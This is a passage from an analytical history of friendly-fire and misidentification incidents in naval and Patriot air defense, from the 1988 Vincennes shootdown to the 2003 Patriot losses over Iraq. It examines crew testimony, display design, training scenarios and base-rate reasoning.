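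Meanwhile, a forward gun had jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell across the control room. The crew sent repeated warnings on two emergency frequencies, one military and one civilian. They could infer little from silence on the military frequency, because the arrival briefing had said that neither Iranians nor airliners would answer there. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not monitoring the civilian frequency because he was busy with takeoff and two control centers.

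Rogers did not fire when the aircraft passed the 20-mile point. Over the next two minutes, by the crew's account, the tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to senior officers, began calling out that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later, killing all 290 people aboard.

| Local time | Nautical miles away | What the ship's computers recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
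|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 feet, Mode III code 6760 | Mode III code 6675 |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 feet, 334 knots, Mode III only | Mode II code 1100, "possible F-14" |
| 10:22 | 25 to 20 | 8,400 feet at 25 miles, still climbing | 12,000 feet at 25 miles, then descending |
| 10:23 | 15 | about 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet |
| 10:24 | 12 to 10 | 12,370 to 12,950 feet, about 380 knots, climbing | 7,800 feet, 445 knots, descending |

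The column from the data tapes is more reliable than the column of reported calls. The tapes are good, and the crew of a second ship confirmed the climb. But Dotterway points out that nobody recorded the internal network, so the "descending" calls come from testimony. Some of those memories may have formed after the missiles hit. Fogarty noticed that the airliner really was at 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the hit, while it was falling into the sea.

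Some of the crew were still getting the correct figures at the end. In a recorded warning at 10:24, a sailor gave the aircraft's speed as 385 knots, which matched the computer's figure.

### Scenario fulfillment

Fogarty could not explain the gap between the tapes and the testimony, so he asked for help from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who had studied combat stress. They arrived after the hearings had closed. They thought the tactical information coordinator became convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 when he heard the Mode II report. From then on he seems to have distorted the data "in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". They called this "scenario fulfillment".

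The experts' "scenario" was a belief that the coordinator had formed a few minutes earlier, that an F-14 was heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings. The experts did not trace that belief to his drills, although the name may suggest that he was reenacting a training exercise. They also thought that he considered the officer in charge of the air defense team weak and had taken over the lead himself, which made others more likely to accept his reports.

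In their account, the expectation did more than lower the criterion. It also changed the evidence the captain received, because an altitude that was rising on the screen was reported to him as falling. Better knowledge of base rates would help with this only if it kept the false belief from forming.

Knowing the base rate might not have prevented the misidentification. Suppose that equipment attaches a fighter's code to one airliner in 1,000 and correctly reads the code of half of all fighters. A fighter is then 500 times as likely as an airliner to produce a fighter reading. Even with 70 airliners for every fighter, as in the regional estimate, the odds after such a reading are about 7 to 1 that the aircraft is a fighter. A crew that knew the civil traffic well but trusted the Mode II reading could reasonably have called Flight 655 an F-14. Knowing the base rate would have helped more at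 the next step, when the crew had to judge whether an F-14 was attacking.

### The same track from USS Sides

The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft and heard the same report of an F-14. The ship's captain, Commander David Carlson, had his fire control radar lock onto the aircraft. A military pilot with a warning receiver would probably have reacted, but this pilot did not. The crew also detected no fighter radar and watched the aircraft climb. Some sailors read its Mode III code and thought it was a regular airline flight that crews called the "Haj". They said they told the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it.

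Cox writes that Carlson concluded it was an airliner. Fogarty's report supports the weaker claim that Carlson judged it no threat. He based this judgment on how far from his ship it would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and past experience. He then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. According to Cox, he did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the cruiser's Aegis radar gave its crew a better picture than he had.

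Both crews served in the same force and had received the same warnings about F-14s, so those warnings alone did not make the mistake inevitable. But the Sides was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was going to pass it rather than fly toward it, so Carlson risked less by waiting. His crew also never saw the Mode II reply on its own equipment. The difference between the ships could therefore have come from evidence, stakes or attention, and one incident is not enough to determine which.

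### Explaining the errors

The false F-14 identification has the clearest explanation. The supervisor's transponder equipment received replies from a range, or "gate", that he set by hand. He set it on the airliner near Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Layers in the air that day were carrying signals unusually far, and Fogarty concluded that the Mode II reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport. Nobody identified the aircraft that replied, but the airliner had no Mode II equipment.

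The cause of the altitude error is more contested. Fogarty blamed stress, and suggested that the coordinator might have misread his screen or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. Rogers later argued that the crew had mixed up two aircraft. After comparing the testimony with the recorded data, Dotterway agreed with Rogers and considered stress less important than Fogarty had.

The Vincennes's computer first gave the airliner the track number 4474. The Sides had separately numbered it 4131, and when the ships shared their data, the computer kept 4131. At 10:21 the number 4474 was reassigned to a friendly jet more than 100 miles away. Cox states as fact that Rogers then asked about 4474 and got an answer about the jet, which was descending toward its carrier.

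Fogarty had rejected a mix-up because no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but someone could still have looked up the airliner's old number, 4474. His timeline shows that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds at about 10:22, when the jet then using that number was flying at 448 knots. That is close to the 445 knots in the crew's reports and far from the airliner's 380. The tapes do not record what Rogers and his senior advisers did at their consoles, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. It cannot explain the F-14 label, which the crew applied a minute before the number came back into use.

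The displays made either error harder to catch. The large screens could not show altitude, and the smaller readouts gave it only as a number, with no indicator of climb or descent. Crowe recommended that the Navy look into adding one. Rogers was using his large screen to follow the gunboats and relied on his adviser for the air picture. The adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he trusted the reports of sailors he had worked with. The surface battle drew the captain's attention away from the air picture and also gave him a reason to expect an air attack.

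### Was the decision reasonable?

Crowe wrote that, given what Rogers believed, "there was no other prudent or responsible course". The aircraft had come from a military airfield during a battle, it was flying toward the ship and not answering warnings, and Rogers had under five minutes to decide. Crowe argued that the crew's identification of the aircraft as an F-14 was not critical, because without it the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also doubted that the altitude reports had determined Rogers's decision, and he held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into the fighting.

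Other officers gave the errors more weight. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty approved of the decision to fire but added that Rogers might not have done so if he had relied only on the ship's computer. Crist also reported an administrative censure of one officer. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation, and nobody else faced discipline.

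Crowe's claim about the F-14 label is hard to accept given how many people a false alarm could kill. Suppose that a captain weighs only lives, and that failing to stop an attack would kill 37 people, as on the Stark. If the only harmless possibility is an airliner with 290 people aboard, he should fire only when he puts the chance of an attack above about 89%. If the only harmless possibility is an F-14 on patrol with a crew of two, the threshold falls to about 5%. These numbers leave out the value of the ship, the danger to the Elmer Montgomery and the greater weight that a captain may give his own crew. Even so, they show that the label affected both the probability of an attack and the number of deaths a captain would expect if he fired by mistake, because it ruled out an airliner full of passengers.

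It is uncertain how much of this came from training. The most direct testimony about expectations comes from Rogers's air warfare adviser, who admitted that his judgment had been influenced by the July 4 warning, the F-14s at Bandar Abbas, an earlier sighting of an F-14 using the same Mode II code, the patrol plane and the gun battle. All of these came from intelligence or events in the Gulf, not from drills. Drills may still have influenced him, since people often cannot tell what has shaped their judgment. But the role of the crew's recent experience in the mistake is documented, while any role of its training scenarios is inferred.

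Fogarty still wanted the training to change. He wrote that if the Navy had to operate around airliners, it had to train with real or simulated ones. He suggested, without giving a figure, that a percentage of the approaching drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners, with the proper transponder codes, close to simulated hostile targets.

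## Navy retraining and Patriot warnings, 1988 to 2002

After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy funded years of research on how crews make decisions about aircraft they cannot identify. The Army used Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War and trusted the system more afterward.

### Ambiguous aircraft in the laboratory

The Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego and the Naval Training Systems Center in Orlando ran the Navy's research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) gives both the Stark and the Vincennes as the reason for the work, so the researchers were trying to prevent misses as well as false alarms. They thought the Navy's existing systems suited all-out war but perhaps not coastal waters. There, an aircraft that ignores a warning may be attacking the ship, harassing it, or flying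 without the right radio.

Altitude alone often can't show whether an aircraft is a threat. Crews generally do not consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat, and they worry more about one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between. Flight 655 was between 12,000 and 13,000 feet when the Vincennes fired. A crew with complete data would weigh about a dozen such clues.

*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes the first ten sessions, held in a six-station copy of an Aegis control room. The scenarios took place in the Persian Gulf, with heavy neutral and friendly traffic and the same modern equipment on all sides. The researchers sorted the contacts into background traffic, "contacts of interest" and "critical contacts of interest". In each scenario, one or more threats of uncertain origin and intent approached the ship, or another ship under its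 protection, and did not answer warnings, but the aircraft then flew away.

The researchers chose that ending because many aircraft that fly close to Navy ships are there to watch or embarrass them. A crew could hold its fire for the whole scenario and come to no harm, and there is no record that the Vincennes crew ever had such a drill. These scenarios were therefore heavy in ambiguous tracks rather than hostile ones, but most tracks on an ordinary watch are routine. Hutchins and Kowalski put the normal background in the real Gulf at 120 to 180 contacts at a time, including ships. A crew that trained only on aircraft that fly away might also learn to wait too long, as the Stark's crew did.

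The open ending also made the sessions hard to score, because no outcome was right or wrong and the researchers could not count hits and false alarms. They looked instead at how each team reached its decision, for example whether it used all its sources and tried to make the pilot reveal his intent. Expert observers listed 148 errors. The most common were losing track of the overall situation (33) and failing to act on something a teammate had reported (21). Late warnings outnumbered premature ones by ten to two. None of the 14 categories specifically covers firing at a harmless aircraft, although the nine failures to respond as the rules of engagement required could include such cases.

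In one scenario, team members repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant an aircraft already declared hostile. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) summarizes later tests in the program, in which some officers also misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and some kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned afterward. The first error fits Dotterway's view that the Vincennes crew mixed up two aircraft, and the last fits the "scenario fulfillment" that Fogarty's experts proposed. Experienced officers evidently make both errors, so the experiments make each explanation more believable but don't help to choose between them.

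Few teams did anything to test how the approaching aircraft would react. Only one turned its ship to see whether the aircraft would follow. A few locked on with fire control radar, but mostly as a step toward firing. Carlson, on the Sides, had also locked on, and he learned something from the pilot's lack of reaction.

### The prototype display

The program's main remedy was a new display for the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. An earlier analysis of these officers' work, cited by Morrison and colleagues, found that 87% of the information they exchanged while assessing a situation involved matching events to ones they had seen before, and 12% involved building a new explanation. If officers judge mostly by comparing events to past cases, the cases they see in training should matter a good deal. This evidence is indirect, because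 these experiments did not vary the mix of cases and measure the effect.

The display plotted each track's past altitude and range. The 1996 design also had an arrow to show climb or descent, the kind of indicator that Crowe had asked the Navy to consider in 1988. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, along with the assumptions an officer had to accept to believe that assessment.

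The designers seem to have changed their minds about background traffic. In 1993 Hutchins and Kowalski expected the display to hide every track except potential contacts of interest. By 1996 the team had decided that the display should not filter the data. Filtering reduces clutter, but it also hides most of the harmless aircraft, so an officer who looks only at the remaining tracks could easily overestimate how many aircraft are hostile.

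Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the display with eight expert teams. Each team played two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the new one added, in balanced order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with numerous targets in a short time, many of them highly ambiguous. At set moments, each team named the most important tracks, and the researchers compared its answer with that of five independent experts.

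With the new display, teams named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. Near the end, they named about as many as they had without it. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They issued about as many warnings as before and exchanged less sensor data by voice. The officers rated the display's usefulness at an average of 5.97 out of 7.

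Quicker action against real threats would have helped the Stark, but it is weaker evidence that the display would prevent another Vincennes, because the published results do not include how often teams fired at neutral aircraft. The teams may have distinguished threats from other aircraft better (a higher d′) or only become more willing to act (a lower criterion). The steady number of warnings is some evidence against a lower criterion, but several of the study's experts doubted that warnings were a good measure in these scenarios. The claim that the evidence panel helps crews avoid firing on friendly and neutral aircraft is based on the officers' ratings.

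Other TADMUS researchers worked on training. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, developed and experimentally tested a method for teaching officers to decide under time pressure. Their main example was an approaching aircraft with unclear intent, and they too used the Stark and the Vincennes as model cases. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, planned a last phase to combine training with the display.

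It is unclear how much of this the fleet adopted. In September 1998, ten years after the shootdown, Schmorrow was still testing how easy the prototype display was to use (*A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*). Laboratory results with a prototype cannot show what crews at sea received.

### Patriot against Scuds

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles as well as aircraft. In the 1991 war against Iraq, crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Scud missiles because, Hawley explains, people cannot work through such an engagement step by step in the time available. He mentions several reports of near misses with friendly aircraft after the system misclassified or misidentified tracks, but he calls them anecdotal and gives no number.

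The Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that no friendly aircraft was lost to Patriot or any other friendly weapon in the 1991 Gulf War. The board attributed this largely to the lack of a serious Iraqi air threat rather than to skill at telling friend from foe. Commanders could keep ground-based and ship-based missiles "weapons tight" against aircraft, meaning that crews could fire only at those they had positively identified as hostile. The board added that losses to these missiles could have been serious if Iraqi aircraft had forced commanders to relax the rule.

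A crew that hardly ever has permission to fire at aircraft will shoot down very few friendly ones, however poor its d′. The clean record of 1991 was therefore weak evidence of Patriot's ability to recognize friendly aircraft. The restriction also protected only aircraft that the system had labeled as aircraft. In principle, a friendly jet that the software misclassified as a ballistic missile would fall under the rules for missiles.

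American fighter pilots had to meet a stricter test before firing: no friendly IFF reply, a positive sign that the aircraft was hostile, and agreement from an outside source such as a radar plane. By the earlier arithmetic, three independent clues with a likelihood ratio of 20 each would have a combined ratio of 8,000, enough to turn odds of 1 to 4,000 that an aircraft was hostile into odds of 2 to 1. The true gain would be smaller because radar planes also use IFF, so the clues overlap. F-18s lacked the equipment to meet the test, and the board says this kept them out of the air battle.

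The Army drew a more flattering lesson from the war. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture after 1991 of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", but it credits Patriot only with "seeming success" against the Scuds. Even a perfect record against missiles would not have shown how often the system misclassified other objects as missiles.

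### Friendly aircraft in tests and exercises

Hawley writes that a series of operational tests showed that Patriot's automatic engagement software misclassified tracks, and that later software upgrades did not fully solve the problem. Users still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with ballistic or anti-radiation missiles. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes, but it never tested whether they could. Hawley does not name, date or count the tests, or say how many tracks they involved, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from his account.

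In exercises in the early 1990s, the services tried operating fighters and missile batteries such as Patriot in the same airspace. The Office of Technology Assessment identified the danger of fratricide as the main constraint on such joint air defense. The Defense Science Board reported that simulated fratricide exceeded 30% in some of the trials. The board thought the figure was too high to take seriously in an absolute sense and blamed a complex procedure that the participants had not practiced.

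The board does not say what the 30% is a share of. It could be the share of friendly aircraft that crews "shot down", which is a false alarm rate, or the share of all "kills" that were friendly, which depends on the scenario mix. Suppose crews shoot down 90% of hostile aircraft and 10% of friendly ones. With equal numbers of each, 10% of the kills are friendly. With four friendly aircraft for every hostile one, that share rises to 31%. So a figure above 30% could come from very poor identification or from moderately poor identification among many friendly aircraft.

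These trials led to a yearly exercise run by the All Service Combat Identification Evaluation Team, or ASCIET, later renamed JCIET. The first took place at Gulfport, Mississippi, in September 1995. The coastal site allowed ships, ground batteries and aircraft to take part together, and Aegis, Patriot and fighters shared data over several networks. After each mission, the organizers quickly prepared a detailed briefing on what had gone wrong with identification and why.

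For a Patriot crew, this was closer to real conditions than a drill with simulated attackers, because real friendly aircraft were flying with transponders that could fail. The board's report does not give the number of friendly aircraft that flew or the number that crews mistakenly "shot down", both of which are needed to calculate a false alarm rate. It also omits the mix of hostile, friendly and civil tracks. Organizers of the later exercises analyzed the causes of fratricide and took their findings to the Joint Staff, the services and senior commanders.

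The board praised the exercise but thought it was a poor way to train people. It lasted two weeks a year, cost about $10 million, and involved too few participants. The board wanted identification practice built into the services' larger exercises, where many more crews would get it. It pointed to the Army's National Training Center, where ground units had improved considerably once their exercises put more emphasis on the problem.

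IFF was a known weakness too. In 1994 American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over Iraq shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then ordered the services to make full use of the Mark XII system and monitor its performance. The board heard conflicting accounts of how well the system worked and asked for a thorough bench and field evaluation. After the losses of 2003, a later Defense Science Board panel wrote that the poor performance of the encrypted Mode 4 query had shown up "in many training exercises", which it did not name. The panel could not understand why this had never led to a lasting fix.

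When friendly transponders are unreliable, a failure to reply is weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. If a quarter of friendly aircraft fail to reply, instead of the 5% in the earlier example, the likelihood ratio of silence drops from 20 to 4. A crew that learned in training to treat silence as strong evidence will overestimate the danger from every friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder, even if it assumes the right base rate.

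The 1996 board also noted that the two most notorious identification failures of recent years, the Vincennes and Black Hawk shootdowns, had both happened outside full-scale war. Some officers told the board that deciding whether to shoot worried them most in such situations. But the board saw no crisis in combat identification and advised the Pentagon to keep its existing programs largely as they were, with an additional $25 million a year for testing and analysis. Five years later, GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (2001) still called for stronger management of the effort.

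### Why the warnings did not change Patriot training

Hawley had given a more specific warning in 1992. While working on a project for the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, he read the research on how people supervise automated systems and became convinced that routine use of automatic mode would lead to trouble. He argued this to the people who developed the system and its training, without success. He then made his case in a paper, "The Human Side of Automation". The project ended that year, and he moved to other work.

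According to Hawley, a senior specialist on the Army team that investigated the 2003 losses later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". The 1992 version was never published, and a report with the same title came out only in 2005, so outsiders cannot easily check how exact the prediction was. Hawley describes the paper as covering automation, not the mix of targets in training. The two subjects are connected, however, because operators learn how far to trust a label partly from how often it is right.

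After 1991 the Army also reduced the experience level of Patriot crews and the amount of operator training. Hawley gives no figures for either cut, but says the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at the battery's control station and at battalion headquarters. These people would have to catch a wrong label, and they had seen fewer tracks of any kind than veterans had.

The way the Army handles test results helps explain why bad results had so little effect on training. If a test reveals a fault in the equipment, the program manager has to produce a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator checks progress. The evaluator can also report training faults to the commands responsible, but they do not have to reply. Hawley saw this happen after a test of new Patriot software in the mid-2000s. The process probably worked much the same way in the 1990s, though he does not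 document an earlier case.

Testers also treated soldiers' performance as secondary and separate from the system's performance. When operators did badly, the usual response was to call it an isolated training problem to be fixed later. Hawley writes that most of these problems were never dealt with. The misclassification of an aircraft could easily go uncorrected, since software engineers could expect the operator to catch the error and trainers might never learn of it.

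An Army official asked how 20 years of work on Patriot under MANPRINT, the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it, had missed the problems behind the 2003 losses. In response, Hawley's team reviewed the available assessments and test reports. The early assessments dealt mainly with controls, displays and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires. The methods hardly changed as the software took over more of the crew's work. Some of the later problems had begun to appear in test results, but the team found no discussion of whether crews could still supervise the system effectively or had enough training to do it.

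The Vincennes does not appear in Patriot's MANPRINT documents, although specialists in the field had discussed it widely. Hawley, who worked in the field, counts the omission as a failure by his profession as well as by the Army. The shootdown would have been a useful case for Patriot's trainers because it showed how a wrong label could go uncorrected in a busy control room.

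## Patriot crews' training and the aircraft over Iraq in 2003

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, Patriot crews were there to shoot down ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, they had no assigned role against aircraft, although they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar.

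No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriot crews were shooting at aircraft at all. The crews thought they were shooting at missiles. The rules that kept crews from firing at aircraft in 1991 had protected only aircraft that the system labeled as aircraft, and in both of the 2003 losses the system had labeled the aircraft as a missile.

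### What the crews had practiced

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF's inquiry into the first loss. The inquiry found that the Patriot crew was fully trained, but that its training had focused on recognizing generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. It also found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

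The complaint about generic threats concerns the kinds of attackers the crew practiced against, which can be unrealistic even when a scenario has a realistic proportion of hostile tracks. The complaint about false alarms is more relevant to base rates, because a crew can practice spotting a false alarm only if the scenario contains harmless tracks that look hostile. The inquiry's public summary doesn't give the number of such tracks the crew had seen.

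Soon after the war, the Army's Center for Lessons Learned prepared a briefing on the incidents. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the briefing found that the officers who oversee a battery's firing had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

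Training on ballistic missiles is hostile-heavy almost by definition, because friendly forces do not normally fire ballistic missiles at their own troops. Once a crew accepts that a track is an incoming missile, it does not need to work out whether the track is friendly or hostile. The crew still has to judge whether the track is a missile at all, but in a drill that question arises only if someone has deliberately put mislabeled tracks into the scenario.

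The Army's board of inquiry criticized the training for "rote drills" and wrote that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to "such a limited standard". Its reports are classified, but Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, identify that standard as Table VIII of the 12 gunnery tables, the exercises through which Patriot crews qualify. Table VIII is the entry-level certification for a crew, and specialists whom Hawley's team interviewed called it a "learners permit". A crew at that level can handle situations where things are as they appear to be, but may have trouble with harder ones.

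If every label on the screen is correct during drills, a crew could practice for months without seeing the system make a mistake, and would have good reason to trust it completely. This would be true even if the scenarios included a realistic share of friendly aircraft. Hawley adds that information about the misclassifications seen in earlier operational tests never reached operator training.

The most detailed public description of the scenarios is in *Missile Defense Certification* (Biggs, 2008), a Navy lieutenant's thesis. It describes a library of 17 scenarios of increasing difficulty. The intermediate ones last 45 to 60 minutes and include minimum raid sizes, hostile aircraft, ballistic missile raids and equipment breakdowns. The thesis relies on a 2004 Army manual, so crews may have trained on something different before the war. The scenarios evidently included friendly aircraft, since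 evaluators checked how the crew used IFF and deducted points for engaging a friendly aircraft. But neither the thesis nor any other public source gives a count of hostile, friendly and civil tracks in any Patriot training scenario.

Under the scoring card, a crew starts the air battle with 200 points and needs 140 to pass. It loses 61 points for each friendly aircraft it engages through its own error, and 30 for each attacker that reaches a defended site because of a crew error. A crew that engages one friendly aircraft therefore fails with at most 139 points, while a crew that lets two attackers through can still pass with exactly 140. The penalty for a false alarm is about twice the penalty for a miss. To maximize its score, a crew should fire only when it thinks a track is more than 67% likely to be hostile.

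So the card, at least in its postwar form, did not encourage crews to shoot at anything doubtful. But crews learn caution from the penalty only if the scenario includes friendly aircraft that look hostile. Without them, a crew could fire at every track labeled "hostile" and never lose the 61 points.

Other documents in the thesis are closer to the Army board's complaint. The drill card for setting up the control station has 47 steps, starting with parking the truck and chocking its wheels. Hawley writes that the Army taught air battles much as it taught this kind of setup work, as a routine to master. An Army task list from 2003, which Biggs also reproduces, has 14 measures for judging an air defense engagement. They include the percentage of enemy aircraft destroyed and the time needed to reload, but none counts friendly aircraft shot down. The closest is a yes-or-no question about whether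 the unit followed the rules of engagement.

Some crews met real friendly aircraft in joint exercises and made mistakes. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a military spokesperson who said that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in an evaluation in March 2000. An exercise in April 2002, less than a year before the war, produced more simulated engagements of friendly forces.

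### 41,000 flights and nine missiles

The Defense Science Board's "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio" covers the 30 days of the war. It is rounded down from about 4,600, which is 41,000 sorties divided by nine engagements.

The nine missiles are only those that Patriot crews engaged, and Iraq fired more. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that the Army's history of the campaign does not fully explain why Patriot failed to target several others. If there were nine more, for example, the ratio would be about 2,300 to 1. The ratio also compares aircraft with ballistic missiles. Among aircraft alone, the hostile share was zero.

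The number of sorties differs from the number of tracks because one flight can appear on many batteries' screens or on none. The board's estimate of "millions" of possible observations seems to come from multiplying the 41,000 sorties by the roughly 60 Patriot fire units in the region (up to 40 American and 22 allied), which gives about 2.5 million. That figure would be exact only if every unit had seen every flight once, and nobody has published the actual number.

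With numbers this large, even a very rare error is likely to happen. Suppose the chance of a crew shooting at a friendly aircraft is one in a million for each observation. Over 2.5 million observations, the expected number of mistakes is about 2.5, and the chance of at least one is roughly 92%. To bring the expected number down to 0.1, the error rate would have to be one in 25 million. No test could confirm a rate like that, since even showing that the rate is below one in a million would take some three million friendly tracks without an error. This is a good argument for protections that do not depend on recognizing the aircraft, such as the safe return corridors that the board recommended.

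The calculation treats the observations as independent. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster around a few unlucky flights, such as those with dead transponders.

The record looks much worse when measured per engagement, since two of the 11 American engagements (18%) were fratricides. According to Hawley, this rate alarmed Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, and led him to ask Hawley's laboratory to investigate. With only 11 engagements, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2% to 52%. The rate also depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 100 missiles at defended areas and the crews had engaged them all while making the same two mistakes, the fratricide share would have been 2%, but coalition aircraft would have been no safer.

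*Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), an article about a *60 Minutes* investigation, reports three friendly targets in 12 uses of the Patriot, or 25%. The three probably include an F-16 that a Patriot battery targeted but did not fire at.

Training and war can also be compared by the time between attacks, which does not require the missing count of friendly tracks. Sixty fire units stood watch for 30 days, or 1,800 battery-days, and engaged nine missiles, an average of one per 200 battery-days. A crew taking a certification test faced a missile raid within the hour. General Vane described the real job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" in an email that Hawley quotes.

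The 200-day figure is a rough average, because several batteries may have tracked the same missile and some sectors were busier than others. Trainers have to compress time, because no one can learn to engage missiles by waiting months for each one, but a crew that has seen only compressed scenarios has never practiced a watch in which nothing hostile appears.

| | Certification scenarios | Iraq, March and April 2003 |
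|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | Raids within 45 to 60 minutes | Nine engaged in 30 days, several others not engaged |
| Hostile aircraft | Included | None flew |
| Friendly aircraft | Apparently included, number unpublished | About 41,000 flights |
| Wrongly labeled tracks | Little practice, according to the inquiries | False missile tracks, and aircraft shown as missiles |

### Tornado ZG710

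At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, early in the war, two RAF Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second aircraft, ZG710, had just begun to descend and was at almost 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a new symbol on its screen, the one for an anti-radiation missile, coming straight toward the battery. The crew queried the track by IFF, got no answer and fired, killing ZG710's pilot and navigator.

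Patriot's software classified a Tornado descending toward its base as an anti-radiation missile. According to the Ministry of Defence, the system recognizes a hostile missile by its flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them. The RAF inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

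The software had the same weakness as the crew's training, since both were designed for threats in general. Broad criteria will catch a missile that intelligence officers did not know Iraq had, but they will also misidentify more friendly aircraft as threats. In signal detection terms, this is the usual result of a lower threshold, which the software had set before anyone in the control station saw the track.

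When the crew sent an IFF query to the track and got no reply, it learned little new, because the lack of a reply had already counted toward the "anti-radiation missile" label. A crew that treats the label and the missing reply as independent evidence will overestimate how strong its evidence is.

The Tornado, ZG710, did not reply to IFF queries because its transponder had a fault. Ground crew had tested the encrypted Mode 4 reply before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had not reported a problem. But there was no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The inquiry thought the most likely cause was a power failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning. There were procedures for aircraft without working IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the fault.

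Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted code. The Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, and the inquiry counted this as a contributing factor. The missing codes may have mattered less than that finding suggests, because a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would also have prevented a Mode 1 reply.

Friendly aircraft in general also often failed to answer identification queries. According to the Army briefing that Government Executive obtained, too few aircraft could be positively identified in past exercises and tests in the region. One reason was that so many friendly units sent queries that they overloaded the transponders. Adding air defense units to a crowded area can therefore make silence weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

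The crew could also have asked someone with a wider view of the airspace. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery. The RAF inquiry considered it likely that a fuller picture would have helped the crew recognize ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Sources differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, and Hawley gives less than ten seconds. They may have measured different intervals, such as the time from the first symbol and the time left after the crew had finished its checks, but neither explains the figure. A minute might have been enough to call the neighboring battery, while ten seconds would have allowed little more than obeying or overruling the label. The RAF inquiry thought that if the crew had waited,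 the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), U.S. Central Command's investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The RAF inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules as a contributing factor because they were not robust enough to keep a crew from engaging a misclassified friendly aircraft.

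The RAF inquiry found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights, although early reports had also suggested that it missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft. The fault lay with the planning, because procedures that accounted for the Patriot batteries' locations might have sent the aircraft on a different route. Aircraft returning to a base behind a battery descend toward the battery, so this one faced the kind of friendly traffic that looks most like an incoming missile.

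### The F-16 near Najaf

About a day later, a Patriot radar roughly 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf locked onto an American F-16. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003) quotes a Washington Post report that the battery was preparing to fire. The F-16 pilot fired first, with an anti-radiation missile that destroyed the radar dish but hurt nobody.

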